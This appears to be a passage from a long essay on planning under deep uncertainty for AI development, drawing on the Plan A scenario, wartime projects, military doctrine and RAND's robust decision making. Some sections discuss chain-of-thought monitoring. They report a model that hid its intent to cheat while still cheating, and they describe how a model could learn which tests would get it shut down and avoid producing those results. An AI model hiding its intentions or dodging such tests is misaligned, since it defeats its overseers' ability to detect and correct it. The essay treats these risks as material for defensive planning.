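Larsen and co-authors wrote a detailed plan because they think most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to describe a plausible, step-by-step scenario in which they work. They call this test "scenario scrutiny" and compare it to the American military's war games over Taiwan, a conflict that nobody can predict well either. In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) argues that rival proposals stay abstract to fit many possible futures, which hides their trade-offs and contradictions from readers. Alexander recalls that the plan was also meant to set a minimum standard, so that anyone with a different policy would have to show that it would end at least as well.

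Larsen also says which assumptions matter most to the plan, as Bensinger had wanted. In the story, developers resume building larger models in January 2030, once both countries trust their defences against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That date could slip without harming the plan, but the plan would be in trouble if the two sides could never agree on whether theft was preventable. Larsen also estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow the last, self-accelerating stage of AI progress about sixfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8.

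Critics soon found specific faults in the plan. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the transition to advanced AI, objected that it would pile up "dry tinder". The two countries would keep adding chips while banning their use for the most dangerous research, and if the rules broke down, someone could use all of that computing power for that research at once. The day after publication, Larsen proposed studying a version that limits the chips themselves, and noted that it would also be easier to enforce. A vaguer call for international cooperation would have had the same weakness if it let chips accumulate, but Davidson would have had no specific provision to criticize.

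Other objections concern the plan's premises. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thought the strongest was that superintelligence isn't coming soon, in which case a slowdown would not be worthwhile. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, for one, found the whole scenario too implausible to know where to start. Many others doubted that either government would agree. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post observed that the group had not considered a simpler option for an American president facing angry voters, taking over the AI companies. Nate Soares doubted that the plan would work as written. He expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, though he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down development altogether.

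Richard Ngo, who had helped to improve the plan, criticised its form. He argued that readers of an optimistic story can't easily tell which events the authors want people to bring about and which they included for realism. He also recommended removing the dates, because readers would fixate on 2040. Zvi answered that critics would then have complained about the missing dates. Alexander, who contributed to the plan, treats the last date as a storytelling convenience and writes in Astral Codex Ten that if the AIs reported needing until 2100, people should wait.

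Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem. Both reactions may be correct. A story has to follow one path, and the authors have worked out only Plan A at length, though they briefly describe four alternatives. Plan A also depends on governments, so no developer could carry it out alone, and developers still have to answer the 2022 challenge. It does show that people can write an end-to-end plan in enough detail for others to find its faults, while saying that they don't expect events to follow it.

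### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project and Apollo did have early roadmaps, as Shah's critic had bet, although neither roadmap was much like a schedule.

In the spring of 1942 the leaders of the American bomb programme knew of several ways to obtain the explosive material but could not tell which would work on an industrial scale. One option was to separate uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and behaves almost identically to the rest in chemical reactions. They could do this by forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers, bending beams of charged atoms with magnets, or spinning the gas in centrifuges. The other option was to make plutonium in a reactor that used either graphite or heavy water. In May, James Conant, who oversaw the work, and his programme chiefs recommended pursuing all five methods, which he estimated would cost perhaps $500 million,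 because choosing one too early might lose the war.

They dropped the centrifuge that November. In 1944, with the barriers still causing problems, General Leslie Groves added thermal diffusion, a method the programme had earlier passed over, and had a plant running within months. By 1945 the separation methods, which had been competitors in 1942, were used in series, with each plant feeding partly enriched uranium to the next.

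The plutonium bomb required a larger change. When the laboratory at Los Alamos opened in 1943, its main design was a gun that would fire one piece of material into another. The physicists already knew that stray neutrons could start the reaction before the pieces met and make the bomb fizzle. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group tested the first plutonium from a production-type reactor and found that it released far too many neutrons for any practical gun. In July J. Robert Oppenheimer abandoned the plutonium gun, and in August he reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives. A small team under Seth Neddermeyer had begun work on implosion in 1943, at first with little support. The implosion bomb worked on its first test in July 1945.

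The gun design thus depended on an assumption about neutrons. Segrè's group was making the right measurement to test it, and the laboratory had an alternative, implosion, when the assumption failed. But the laboratory had not decided in advance what reading would make it abandon the gun, and implosion was far from ready when the laboratory had to rely on it.

When President Kennedy set Apollo the goal in May 1961 of landing on the Moon before the end of the decade, NASA had not decided how to get there. One giant rocket could fly straight to the surface and back. Smaller rockets could carry up the parts of a ship for assembly in Earth orbit. Or a single rocket could take a ship to lunar orbit, from which a light lander would go down and return. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, campaigned for lunar orbit because the heavy ship and the fuel for the trip home would never have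 to land. Many colleagues disliked the idea because two craft would have to meet far from rescue, and nobody had yet managed that even near Earth.

In July 1962, more than a year after Kennedy's speech, NASA decided to land on the Moon with a separate craft that would rejoin the main spacecraft in lunar orbit. It had already hired a company to build the main spacecraft, and now needed a second version that could dock with the lander. Astronauts practised bringing two craft together near Earth in the Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966. By 1967 planners had set out a sequence of missions, lettered A to G, to test the equipment and then land. The lander was late the following year, so they changed the sequence and sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without one.

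In both projects, the leaders knew early what they were trying to achieve and which problems stood in the way, and they kept working on several solutions until evidence or lack of time forced them to choose. This supports the critics, who asked for about this much planning. It also supports Shah's remark that detailed roadmaps describe large projects badly, since nobody in 1942 or 1961 could have accurately predicted the next three years. But two famous successes can't show that the roadmaps caused the success, because people seldom remember projects that had roadmaps and failed.

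The projects also differed from AI on the point Yudkowsky cares about most, because their leaders could usually fail and continue. A fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three Apollo astronauts, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft and went on to the Moon. The Manhattan Project did face one possible error that nobody could have undone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. No experiment could have settled the question safely, so Hans Bethe and others calculated before the first test that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. They could do what Yudkowsky says AI developers must do because they had a reliable theory of how the atoms in air would behave. AI researchers don't yet have such a theory for superintelligence.

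## How military planners plan for plans to fail

Los Alamos had not decided in advance what measurement would make it abandon the plutonium gun, and it had no finished alternative. People who take the third view of AI planning think a developer should prepare both the threshold and the alternative ahead of time. Armies have worked this way the longest. Their staffs write detailed plans knowing that an enemy will try to wreck them, so they also prepare changes to those plans in advance.

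### Moltke and Eisenhower

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian General Staff, wrote in an 1871 essay on strategy that no plan can be certain "beyond the first contact with the main hostile force" (Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell's translation, as quoted on WIST, a reference site for quotations). He thought nobody could see past the first battle because victory or defeat changes the situation so much. His claim is narrower than the saying opponents of detailed plans like to quote, that no plan survives contact with the enemy.

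Moltke thought planners could settle a great deal before that battle. He wrote in the same essay that an army can hardly ever correct a mistake in its first assembly, but that its staff can work out the assembly long in advance. In 1870 his own staff had used its railway timetables to bring more than 450,000 men to the French frontier in under three weeks.

The other favourite quotation is Dwight Eisenhower's "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything". The Eisenhower Library dates it to a speech he gave as president on 14 November 1957 to the National Defense Executive Reserve, civilians who would take government posts in an emergency. He said he had heard it long ago in the Army, and illustrated it with a story that *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything* (2019) recounts. Before the First World War, Army instructors taught with maps of Alsace-Lorraine. Reformers decided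 that the region had nothing to do with American forces and switched to maps of the United States, a few years before the Army fought in Alsace-Lorraine.

Shtar, in a post with the same title, quotes the lines that followed. Eisenhower said that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so the first thing to do is discard the old plans and start again. But he added that people who haven't been planning can't start to work, "intelligently at least". He was urging his audience to plan more. In April 1958, when he asked Congress to reorganise the Defense Department, he called for "one single basic scheme, under single direction", which he named the strategic plan.

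Moltke's remark supports Shah's limited horizon, at least for the details. Eisenhower's remark is closer to Bensinger's reasoning. Bensinger wanted a plan even though he expected it to be wrong, because people learn what a problem depends on by trying to write a plan for it.

### Branches, sequels and decision points

American officers now learn procedures that reflect both remarks. Joint Publication 5-0, the main document in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series*, covers planning for operations that involve several services. The U.S. Army's counterpart, *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process* (2019), uses much the same vocabulary.

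In military planning, an assumption is something planners treat as true because they can't continue planning without it. They write it down and try to replace it with a fact as information comes in. They aren't supposed to assume away an enemy's ability because it is inconvenient.

A branch is an option built into the plan for a foreseen change of circumstances, such as the destruction of a bridge. A sequel is an operation that follows the current one, and planners may prepare different sequels for victory, defeat and stalemate. A decision point is a place or time at which the commander expects to have to make a choice. The commander's critical information requirements are the few facts needed for those choices, about the enemy, the surroundings or the commander's own forces. Thousands of reports may arrive during a battle, and staff officers use the list to pick out those the commander must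 hear at once.

Staff officers bring these elements together in a decision support matrix. Suppose a brigade means to cross a river by the northern bridge at dawn. The road forks well short of the river, and a column that had passed the fork would need most of a day to turn round and reach the southern bridge. The matrix might include these rows:

| Decision and deadline | What the commander needs to know | Who finds out | Prepared choices |
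|---|---|---|---|
| Which bridge to use, by 22:00, at the fork | Can the northern bridge carry tanks? | Scouts at the bridge from 16:00 | If yes, continue north; if no, take the southern road |
| Where to send the reserve, by 04:00 | Has enemy armour left the town to the east? | Drones over the town's western exit | If yes, block the eastern road; if no, cross with the brigade |
| Whether to pursue, by noon, after crossing | Is the enemy withdrawing, and does the brigade have a day's fuel? | Forward units and supply officers | If both, pursue; otherwise, dig in on the far bank |

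The commander would like to decide about the bridge as late as possible, since the enemy could destroy it at any time. But the southern bridge stops being a practical option at 22:00, whatever the enemy does, so the scouts must start watching early enough to report before then. The staff work out when the scouts must start by counting back from the prepared action and allowing for its lead time.

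Eisenhower faced a decision of this sort in June 1944. The moon and tides suited a landing in Normandy only from 5 to 7 June, and then not for about two weeks. He had chosen the 5th, but early on the 4th his meteorologists forecast a storm, so he postponed the landing by a day and recalled convoys already at sea. Before dawn on the 5th they predicted a short break in the weather, and he ordered the invasion to go ahead. He couldn't wait to see the weather on the morning of the 6th, because the ships had to be off the French coast by then.

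The U.S. Army has a shorter procedure for events that fit no branch. Leaders compare the situation with the existing order, determine what kind of decision they need to make, develop one course of action without comparing alternatives, check it and issue it. They accept a timely answer that serves the commander's purpose even if it isn't the best one. If their whole understanding of the problem has changed, they go back to the hypotheses and conclusions behind the operation, which the Army calls reframing. An existing plan is useful even then, because it records what they used to believe.

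A commander who reaches a decision point may depart from the matrix, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as "paramount". The same freedom is more awkward in an AI company, where the person who can waive a pause that the plan calls for may also be someone whose company would lose money by pausing.

### Intent, and where the detail goes

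Commanders can't foresee everything their subordinates will meet, and they may be unable to contact them during battle. They therefore state their intent, a short description of the operation's broader purpose, key tasks and end state (the conditions they want to exist when it is over). When the rest of the plan no longer fits the situation, subordinates use the intent to decide for themselves. For example, a company ordered to cross a river by the northern bridge might find the bridge destroyed. If it knew that the purpose was to keep the enemy from reaching a port, and that a key task was to hold the road on the far bank by noon, it could look for boats instead of waiting for instructions.

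The U.S. Army separates conceptual planning, such as setting objectives and broadly sequencing the operation, from detailed planning, such as working out movement tables and fuel consumption. The two affect each other. If the deployment schedule shows the tanks can't arrive before May, the commander needs a different concept for April. A rough plan would have hidden that conflict, just as an AI developer's vague promise to review suspicious actions can hide a shortage of reviewers.

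A plan can be detailed without controlling subordinates closely. The U.S. Army wants planners to specify what units must coordinate and let subordinates decide much of how to do it. It quotes its 1905 field regulations, under which an order should contain everything beyond the subordinate's own authority, "but nothing more". The step-by-step methods for staff officers are in a separate planning manual, FM 5-0, which the Army reintroduced, according to its *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

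Planners also concentrate detail on the near term. A large headquarters usually has one group managing the present operation, another preparing branches from it, and a third working on sequels in broader terms. Supply officers need to know exactly how much fuel tomorrow's march will take because they have to load it tonight, but they don't need an exact figure for a battle next month, which may happen somewhere else or not at all. Army planners learn not to dictate events too far ahead or treat a plan as a script.

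A developer could divide its plan in the same way. It could be exact about the model it will train this year and, for superintelligence, give only the purpose, main assumptions and conditions for proceeding. Shah's method covers the first part. His objection to end-to-end plans applies much less to the second, because that part needs no timetable.

### Assumption-based planning

Branches deal with changes that planners have foreseen. Plans also fail because of assumptions that planners didn't notice they were making. RAND developed a method for finding these assumptions, which James Dewar and three colleagues set out in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), a report for the US Army. The Army had organised itself for four decades around a possible Soviet attack in Europe, and that threat was disappearing while RAND was developing the method.

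The method starts with an existing plan. Planners list its assumptions, both stated and unstated. To find them, they look for sentences about what "will" happen and ask what would have to be true for each action to make sense. An army that builds new barracks in Germany, for example, must be assuming that it will keep troops there.

Planners then apply two tests to each assumption. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would require the plan to change. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it within the period of the plan. Planners have to judge which events are plausible but don't have to assign them probabilities, which makes the method usable under deep uncertainty. They can then work on the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable and set aside the rest.

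For each of these assumptions, planners choose signposts, shaping actions to help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions to prepare the organisation in case it fails. Both kinds of action begin now, whereas a branch is carried out only if it is needed.

The weak point is judging whether an assumption could plausibly fail. A staff whose budget depends on an assumption may struggle to imagine it failing, and the beliefs that everyone in an organisation shares are the hardest to list. Hostile outside readers can help with both problems if the organisation lets them see the plan.

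### An AI assumption, step by step

Suppose a developer plans to let AI agents do research inside the company for the next three years. Each agent writes out its reasoning before acting, and a second model checks this text for signs of sabotage. The plan describes the monitor and its staff, but it never states the assumption that the agents' written reasoning will continue to reveal what they are trying to do. A reviewer finds this assumption by asking why the company monitors the text.

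The reviewer next asks what the company would do if the text revealed nothing. If the company would stop letting agents change its training code, the assumption is load-bearing.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several developers and research groups, describes ways that monitoring a model's written reasoning could fail. Developers may adopt models that do their intermediate reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Heavier training aimed only at correct answers may make the written reasoning less readable. Developers may also train directly against what the reasoning contains. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in an experiment published the same year, penalising a model whenever it wrote that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong pressure, the model learned to leave out the intention and often went on cheating.

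As a signpost, the developer could have a test version of each new model attempt sabotage in 1,000 runs, and count how many attempts the monitor catches with and without the reasoning text. Suppose the monitor catches 950 with the text and 600 from the agents' actions alone, so the text adds 350 catches. If the figures for the next model are 750 and 700, the text adds only 50. A developer that tracked only the catches made without the text would see an improvement from 600 to 700 and miss the failing assumption. Staged sabotage may be easier to spot than real sabotage, so the developer should also measure how hard a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. An even earlier signpost would be a proposal within the company to build a model that reasons without words.

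The developer could take shaping actions, such as forbidding training on the content of the reasoning and requiring its safety staff to approve any design change that would make the reasoning less informative. It could also try to persuade competitors to do the same, since a rival with a faster but unreadable model would make the rule harder to keep. It could hedge by improving monitors that rely only on the agents' actions, investing in interpretability, and working out which permissions the agents would lose if the reasoning stopped being useful.

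Work on the hedges has to begin before the signposts appear. Shah's median guess was that readable reasoning would stay useful for about four years, so he thought it about as likely as not to fail sooner. If a replacement takes three years to develop and the company starts only when the reasoning has become useless, it will have to restrict its agents for three years or run them without adequate supervision. The company must also set a trigger, which is the number of catches at which it would act.

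### The German deployment of 1914

When Germany mobilised in August 1914, its General Staff had one up-to-date deployment plan, which grew out of the work of Alfred von Schlieffen, who had led the staff until the start of 1906, and his successor, Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth. Seven of the eight field armies would go west and try to defeat France, by way of Belgium, before Russia was ready. About 11,000 trains would run to a common timetable. German troops also had to take Liège, a fortified railway centre in neutral Belgium, within days and before the main armies had assembled, so mobilising meant invading Belgium almost immediately.

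On 1 August the German ambassador in London reported that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany didn't attack it. The Kaiser told the younger Moltke to send the army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that the result would be a disorganised crowd without supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle would have given a different answer. Within hours Berlin learned that the ambassador had misunderstood, and the advance in the west went ahead.

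The General Staff had kept a separate plan for a large deployment in the east, but stopped updating it in 1913. Hermann von Staab, a German general with railway experience, later argued that the railways could still have taken four of the seven western armies east by mid-August. If he was right, Moltke overstated how much the timetable constrained him.

Historians disagree about how much the plan mattered. In *War by Timetable* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor blamed the mobilisation schedules for carrying governments into a war they hadn't intended. Fritz Fischer emphasised the aims of Germany's leaders, and argued that the plan served a war they were willing to start. Marc Trachtenberg argued that statesmen understood what mobilisation meant and didn't lose control by accident. Terence Zuber claimed that there had never been a Schlieffen Plan, and that German officers invented it after the war to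 blame the younger Moltke for failing to follow it. Terence Holmes, Robert Foley and others rejected Zuber's claim.

The case is therefore poor evidence that a detailed plan caused the war. It better supports the narrower claim that the staff had no current plan for another option when the Kaiser wanted one. Keeping the eastern plan up to date would have taken more detailed planning. The timetable was also rigid because so many trains depended on one another and the first moves could not wait. An AI company is more likely to create such rigidity through data-centre contracts and promised release dates than through a safety plan.

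### War Plan Orange

In the first decade of the twentieth century, American officers began planning for a war with Japan under the code name Orange, and they revised the plan for more than thirty years. Edward Miller traces the revisions in *War Plan Orange* (1991). The outline changed little. Planners expected Japan to seize the Philippines and other territory. The American fleet would then fight its way across the Pacific, and a blockade and bombardment would force Japan to give in.

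The planners disagreed about how fast to advance. Some wanted the fleet to sail for Manila almost at once, while others wanted to take islands step by step and turn them into bases. Between the world wars, officers at the Naval War College in Newport played well over a hundred games of a war with Japan, moving model ships across a gridded floor while umpires worked out the damage. The games helped to show that a fleet rushing to the Philippines could arrive damaged and short of fuel, with nowhere to make repairs. By the mid-1930s the more cautious planners had largely won the argument, and the planned route led through the Marshall and Caroline islands.

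A slow advance required things the Navy lacked or had barely tried, such as large floating docks, refuelling at sea, and marines trained to storm defended beaches. The services worked on these before the war. Each was useful whichever islands the fleet attacked, which made it a good hedge in assumption-based planning terms.

Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said that the war games had prepared the Navy for everything except the kamikaze attacks. He exaggerated, since Japan surprised the fleet at Pearl Harbor and its torpedoes had a longer range than American officers expected. Many planners had also looked forward to a great battle between battleships, but aircraft carriers and submarines did much of the fighting. The campaign of 1943 to 1945 nevertheless followed the outline of the plan fairly closely.

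The Prussian army had pioneered the modern war game and German staff officers played constantly, so war games alone don't explain the difference from 1914. The American planners had rival camps that kept two strategies under consideration for decades, and the ocean gave them many months to change their minds after the fighting began. The German staff had dropped its main alternative and had only days. One case on each side is too little evidence to tell which of these differences mattered most.

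### What AI companies could copy

AI developers can easily adopt the military's paperwork. A developer can list its assumptions and link each safety test to a decision, with a deadline based on how long the response takes. Shah named several observations that might change his company's course. A military staff would recognise these as information requirements and ask which decision each one would inform and by when it was needed.

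Commander's intent would be useful to AI companies too. An engineer who notices something strange in a training run at three in the morning may find no rule that covers it. If the company has told its staff that keeping control of the model matters more than a week of training, the engineer can stop the run and explain later.

The military principle of unity of command doesn't transfer to competing AI companies. Eisenhower could ask for one plan under single direction because the services had a common superior. A chief executive can order a pause in one company but not in its competitors, so the value of a pause depends on what those competitors do. The AI Futures Project dealt with this by assuming an agreement between governments. A company acting alone can still decide in advance what it will do if its rivals join the pause and if they don't.

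Rehearsal transfers only partly to AI safety planning. Larsen likened his test of policy proposals to the American military's war games over Taiwan. People can usefully play a rival company, a regulator or a worried board, but superintelligence is harder to play. An officer at Newport could stand in for a Japanese admiral because both were human and the umpires had reasonable figures for the ships' speed, armour and range. A person playing a superintelligence can only try strategies that a person would think of, so an exercise that the human side wins proves little. The Newport umpires also drew on the records of earlier naval wars, whereas superintelligence would be one of Knight's cases without precedent.

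The demand that developers publish their plans also departs from military practice. Armies keep their decision points and information requirements secret because an enemy who knew them could stage activity to mislead them. Similarly, a model may learn from its training data which test results would make its developer shut it down, and if its aims were wrong, it could try to avoid producing those results. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing its assumptions, decisions and prepared responses, while showing the exact tests only to outside reviewers. Bensinger's challenge already allowed for this.

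## Robust decision making: testing a strategy against many futures

War games and assumption-based planning rely on people to imagine how a plan might fail, and people usually stop after a handful of possibilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed using a computer for part of this work. Their method, developed at RAND, became known as robust decision making. Analysts simulate a strategy in hundreds or thousands of futures, find what the failures have in common, and change the strategy to deal with them.

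### Models that can't predict

The method has its roots in an argument about war simulations. In the early 1980s RAND was putting a lot of effort into computer models of combat, which were detailed but plainly imperfect. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and a British task force set sail, everyone knew which forces would meet, and there was time to run the models first. RAND's sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying the models were meant to provide insight, and the sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

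Steven Bankes gave an answer in 1993. Some models gather everything known about a system and, once someone has validated them, can stand in for it. Others are exploratory: analysts run them many times under different assumptions to see what follows from each. No single run is a forecast. But suppose a British planner had run the Falklands models under hundreds of assumptions about Argentine missiles, and one mix of ships had done badly whenever the missiles worked well. The planner would have had a reason to take different ships without knowing how good the missiles were. (They turned out to be better than the British expected.)

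In the usual approach, which RAND calls "predict-then-act", the parties first agree on how likely various futures are and then rank their options. In robust decision making, analysts start with a strategy, find the conditions under which it would fail, and only then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. This suits disputes in which each side is sure of a different forecast, because both can still accept, for example, that a strategy fails if the river falls below a certain level.

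### The steps, on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in seven American states and part of Mexico. Between 2010 and 2012, the states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the largest dams, studied whether the river could meet demand over the next fifty years. With RAND's help, they used robust decision making to look for weaknesses in the water system and ways to respond to them.

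The work begins with framing. Analysts and the people affected write down the uncertainties they can't control, the actions they could take, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures by which they will judge success. On the Colorado the uncertainties were the river's flow, the demand for water and the future operating rules. The actions included conservation in cities and on farms, reuse of wastewater, and desalination. The relationships were already in a computer model that Reclamation used for its planning, which simulated the river and twelve reservoirs month by month to 2060. One measure of success was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet. Another was whether the upper states let an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow down to the lower ones. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot, and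 is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

The analysts then simulated the system in 23,508 futures, one for each combination of 1,959 river flow sequences, six demand scenarios and two operations scenarios. Some of the flow sequences came from the historical record, some from reconstructions of the climate before there were gauges, and some from climate models. The analysts did not have to estimate how likely any of the futures was.

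To compare strategies across futures, analysts often use regret. If v(a, s) is the value of strategy a in future s, its regret there is

R(a, s) = max v(a′, s) − v(a, s),

where the maximum is over all the strategies a′ under consideration. A strategy that scores 60 in a future where the best available one scores 70 has a regret of 10. Regret separates a poor strategy from a poor future. In a drought so severe that every strategy fails equally, every strategy has zero regret, so a low figure doesn't mean that things will turn out well.

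The next step is scenario discovery, the search for conditions that the failures share. The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM treats each simulated future as a point in a space with one dimension for each uncertainty, such as average flow, length of drought and growth in demand. It starts with a box around all the points. It tries removing a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the points, from each side in turn, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of points where the strategy failed. Then it repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, which limits the damage from one unlucky cut.

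PRIM produces a series of shrinking boxes, and the analyst has to choose one. Suppose a strategy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and one box holds 180 futures, of which 150 are failures. Its coverage is 75%, because it contains 150 of the 200 failures, and its density is 83%, because 150 of its 180 futures are failures. A tighter box might reach a density of 97% but contain only half the failures. Analysts also prefer a box that limits only two or three uncertainties, because people can remember it and argue about it. If many failures lie outside the chosen box, analysts can remove the futures inside it and run PRIM again to find another. The method works less well when failure depends on a combination of variables, such as demand exceeding supply, because a region with a sloping edge doesn't fit neatly into a box. Analysts can partly correct for this by combining the variables before they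 run PRIM.

Across thousands of runs for the Colorado River, the search found that the lower states were vulnerable under existing management if the river had both a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million.

The analysts and the states then revised the strategy by assembling four packages of projects and writing a rule for starting them. Each simulated year, a manager in the model checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, and the river's flow over the previous five years. If these had dropped below set values, the manager started the next project on a list. Evan Bloom, who extended the study in 2015, compared adaptive strategies like this one with two fixed ones. He measured regret as the extra water needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Carrying on as before did badly when the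 river was low, as did building everything when it was high. The adaptive strategies did fairly well in both cases, although they built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

Finally, the analysts set out the trade-offs without saying which package was right. In futures where the river was declining, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmentally focused projects cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion, but the lake ran critically low more often. The analysts also found many futures in which nothing on the list was enough. Bloom calculated that if planners thought a severe decline was about 30% likely, they would probably need something more drastic, such as water markets or new pricing. He used a probability only at the end, as a threshold that planners could compare with their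 own beliefs.

From 2012 to 2021 the river's flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year, the lowest for any ten years on record and lower than in the drought the analysts had described. Both reservoirs fell to historic lows. In the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), officials concede that two decades of responses were not robust enough. They partly blame the probabilistic forecasts used in earlier planning, which hadn't conveyed the real danger. Research begun in 2004 to improve the forecasts had helped only a little. Analysts had used scenario discovery to identify the danger correctly in 2012, but the states and the federal government still didn't do enough about it.

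### An invented example for an AI developer

The same steps can be worked by hand on a small example with invented numbers. A developer is considering three strategies: press ahead, slow down early, or continue and stop if it sees a warning. It considers three futures: alignment is easy, alignment is hard with visible warning of trouble, or alignment is hard with no warning. Scores run from 0 to 100 and cover both the benefits of AI and the harm avoided. The regret is in brackets after each score.

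| Strategy | Easy | Hard, visible warning | Hard, no warning | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press ahead | 100 (0) | 20 (50) | 10 (40) | 50 |
| Slow early | 60 (40) | 70 (0) | 50 (0) | 40 |
| Continue, stop on warning | 90 (10) | 65 (5) | 15 (35) | 35 |

If the developer wants to keep its largest possible regret small, it should continue and be ready to stop. That strategy scores fairly close to the best available in the first two futures and has its largest regret in the third. It does badly when alignment is hard and there are no warning signs, a failure region that can be found here without an algorithm.

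The developer can then ask how likely that future would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the second future has a probability of 0.2 and the third a probability of q, which leaves 0.8 − q for the first. The expected scores are

- slow early: 60(0.8 − q) + 70(0.2) + 50q = 62 − 10q
- continue, stop on warning: 90(0.8 − q) + 65(0.2) + 15q = 85 − 75q

The two are equal when q = 23/65, or about 0.35. Above that, slowing early is better. (Pressing ahead scores 84 − 90q, which is always lower than the adaptive strategy's score.) If the second future has a probability of 0.4 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.25, because that leaves less probability for the easy future, in which slowing sacrifices a lot.

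Two people could disagree a lot about q and still agree on what to do, as long as both estimates were on the same side of the threshold. If their estimates were on opposite sides, say 5% and 60%, they would know that they disagreed about whether danger would be visible in time, which the adaptive strategy depends on. Evidence on that question would help them more than further debate about whether alignment is hard in general.

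The developer could also try to improve the strategy, for example by keeping its most capable models away from its training code and security systems until they have passed long trials. Suppose this lowers the score by 10 points if alignment is easy, makes no difference if there is a warning, and raises it by 20 points if there isn't. The revised scores are 80, 65 and 35, and the maximum regret falls from 35 to 20. Slowing early now does better than the revised strategy only when q exceeds about 0.43. If q is below about 0.27, the restrictions lower the average score. Experiments would have to test whether any real restriction gains as much, but the developer can use the calculation to work out how large the gain needs to be.

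### Several meanings of "robust"

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimising the maximum regret in 1951. This is one of several ways to define robustness, and they don't all favour the same strategy in the invented example.

| Criterion | Rule | Choice among the original three |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Smallest maximum regret | Continue, stop on warning |
| Maximin | Best worst score | Slow early |
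| Equal weights | Highest average score | Slow early |
| Satisficing at 50 | Scores at least 50 in the most futures | Slow early |
| Satisficing at 65 | Scores at least 65 in the most futures | Continue, stop on warning |

Satisficing means looking for results that are good enough. In large studies, analysts often report the share of futures in which a strategy meets a minimum standard t:

D(a) = (number of futures where v(a, s) ≥ t) ÷ (number of futures tested).

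Someone who partly trusts a forecast can use a mixed rule of a kind that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. The rule gives weight z to a strategy's expected value under the best available forecast and weight 1 − z to its worst value. Here z measures how much trust the forecast deserves, which Knight distinguished from the estimate itself. The rule reduces to expected value when z = 1 and to maximin when z = 0.

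Analysts can therefore change the recommendation by changing the criterion, or even the standard within a criterion. The recommendation is to continue if a developer sets "good enough" at 65, but to slow down if it chooses 50. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either number. Wanting robustness doesn't by itself justify stopping at good enough either, since analysts could instead look for the best strategy on a measure that already takes robustness into account.

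Minimax regret has an odder weakness, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Removing an option that no one using the criterion would choose can change which of the others they choose. If pressing ahead is taken off the list, the best available score in the easy future falls from 100 to 90. Slowing early then has a maximum regret of 30, while the adaptive strategy still has 35, so slowing early becomes the choice. In a company or a legislature, someone could add an extreme proposal just to change which of the other options is chosen.

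The scores contain the most important value judgments. If the developer gave the adaptive strategy 9 points in the third future instead of 15, its maximum regret would rise to 41 and slowing early would become the preferred strategy. The choice depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than years of delayed benefits, and anyone who thinks human extinction can't be measured on the same scale as slower economic growth will reject the table. A single score also doesn't show who gains and who loses.

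Supporters of the method don't claim that it removes these judgments. They recommend showing results under several criteria, and researchers working on the Colorado River have designed procedures in which the parties choose a criterion after seeing what each would lead to. This gives the parties more information, but it also lets them pick whichever criterion supports the strategy they already wanted. An AI company judging its own strategy would be tempted to do this. It could reduce the problem by publishing the whole table of scores so that outsiders could apply their own criterion.

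### Who chooses the futures

A strategy can look robust because the analyst left out the futures in which it fails. Reclamation used a version of the method again for the rules that will replace those expiring in 2026, and its documents show how much the method depends on analysts' choices.

This time the agency tested its options in 400 futures. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how analysts chose them. They took all 200 flow sequences from three collections, based on recent flows, climate models and a continued drying trend. They added 50 from a collection modelled on a sixteenth-century drought and 150 from a large collection that combined climate projections with the ancient record. They picked these last two groups with an algorithm that fills gaps by repeatedly choosing the sequence least like those already chosen. Before picking the 150,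 they discarded 996 of the 5,600 candidates as too wet, because they thought such high flows were dubious and didn't want them to shift the whole set.

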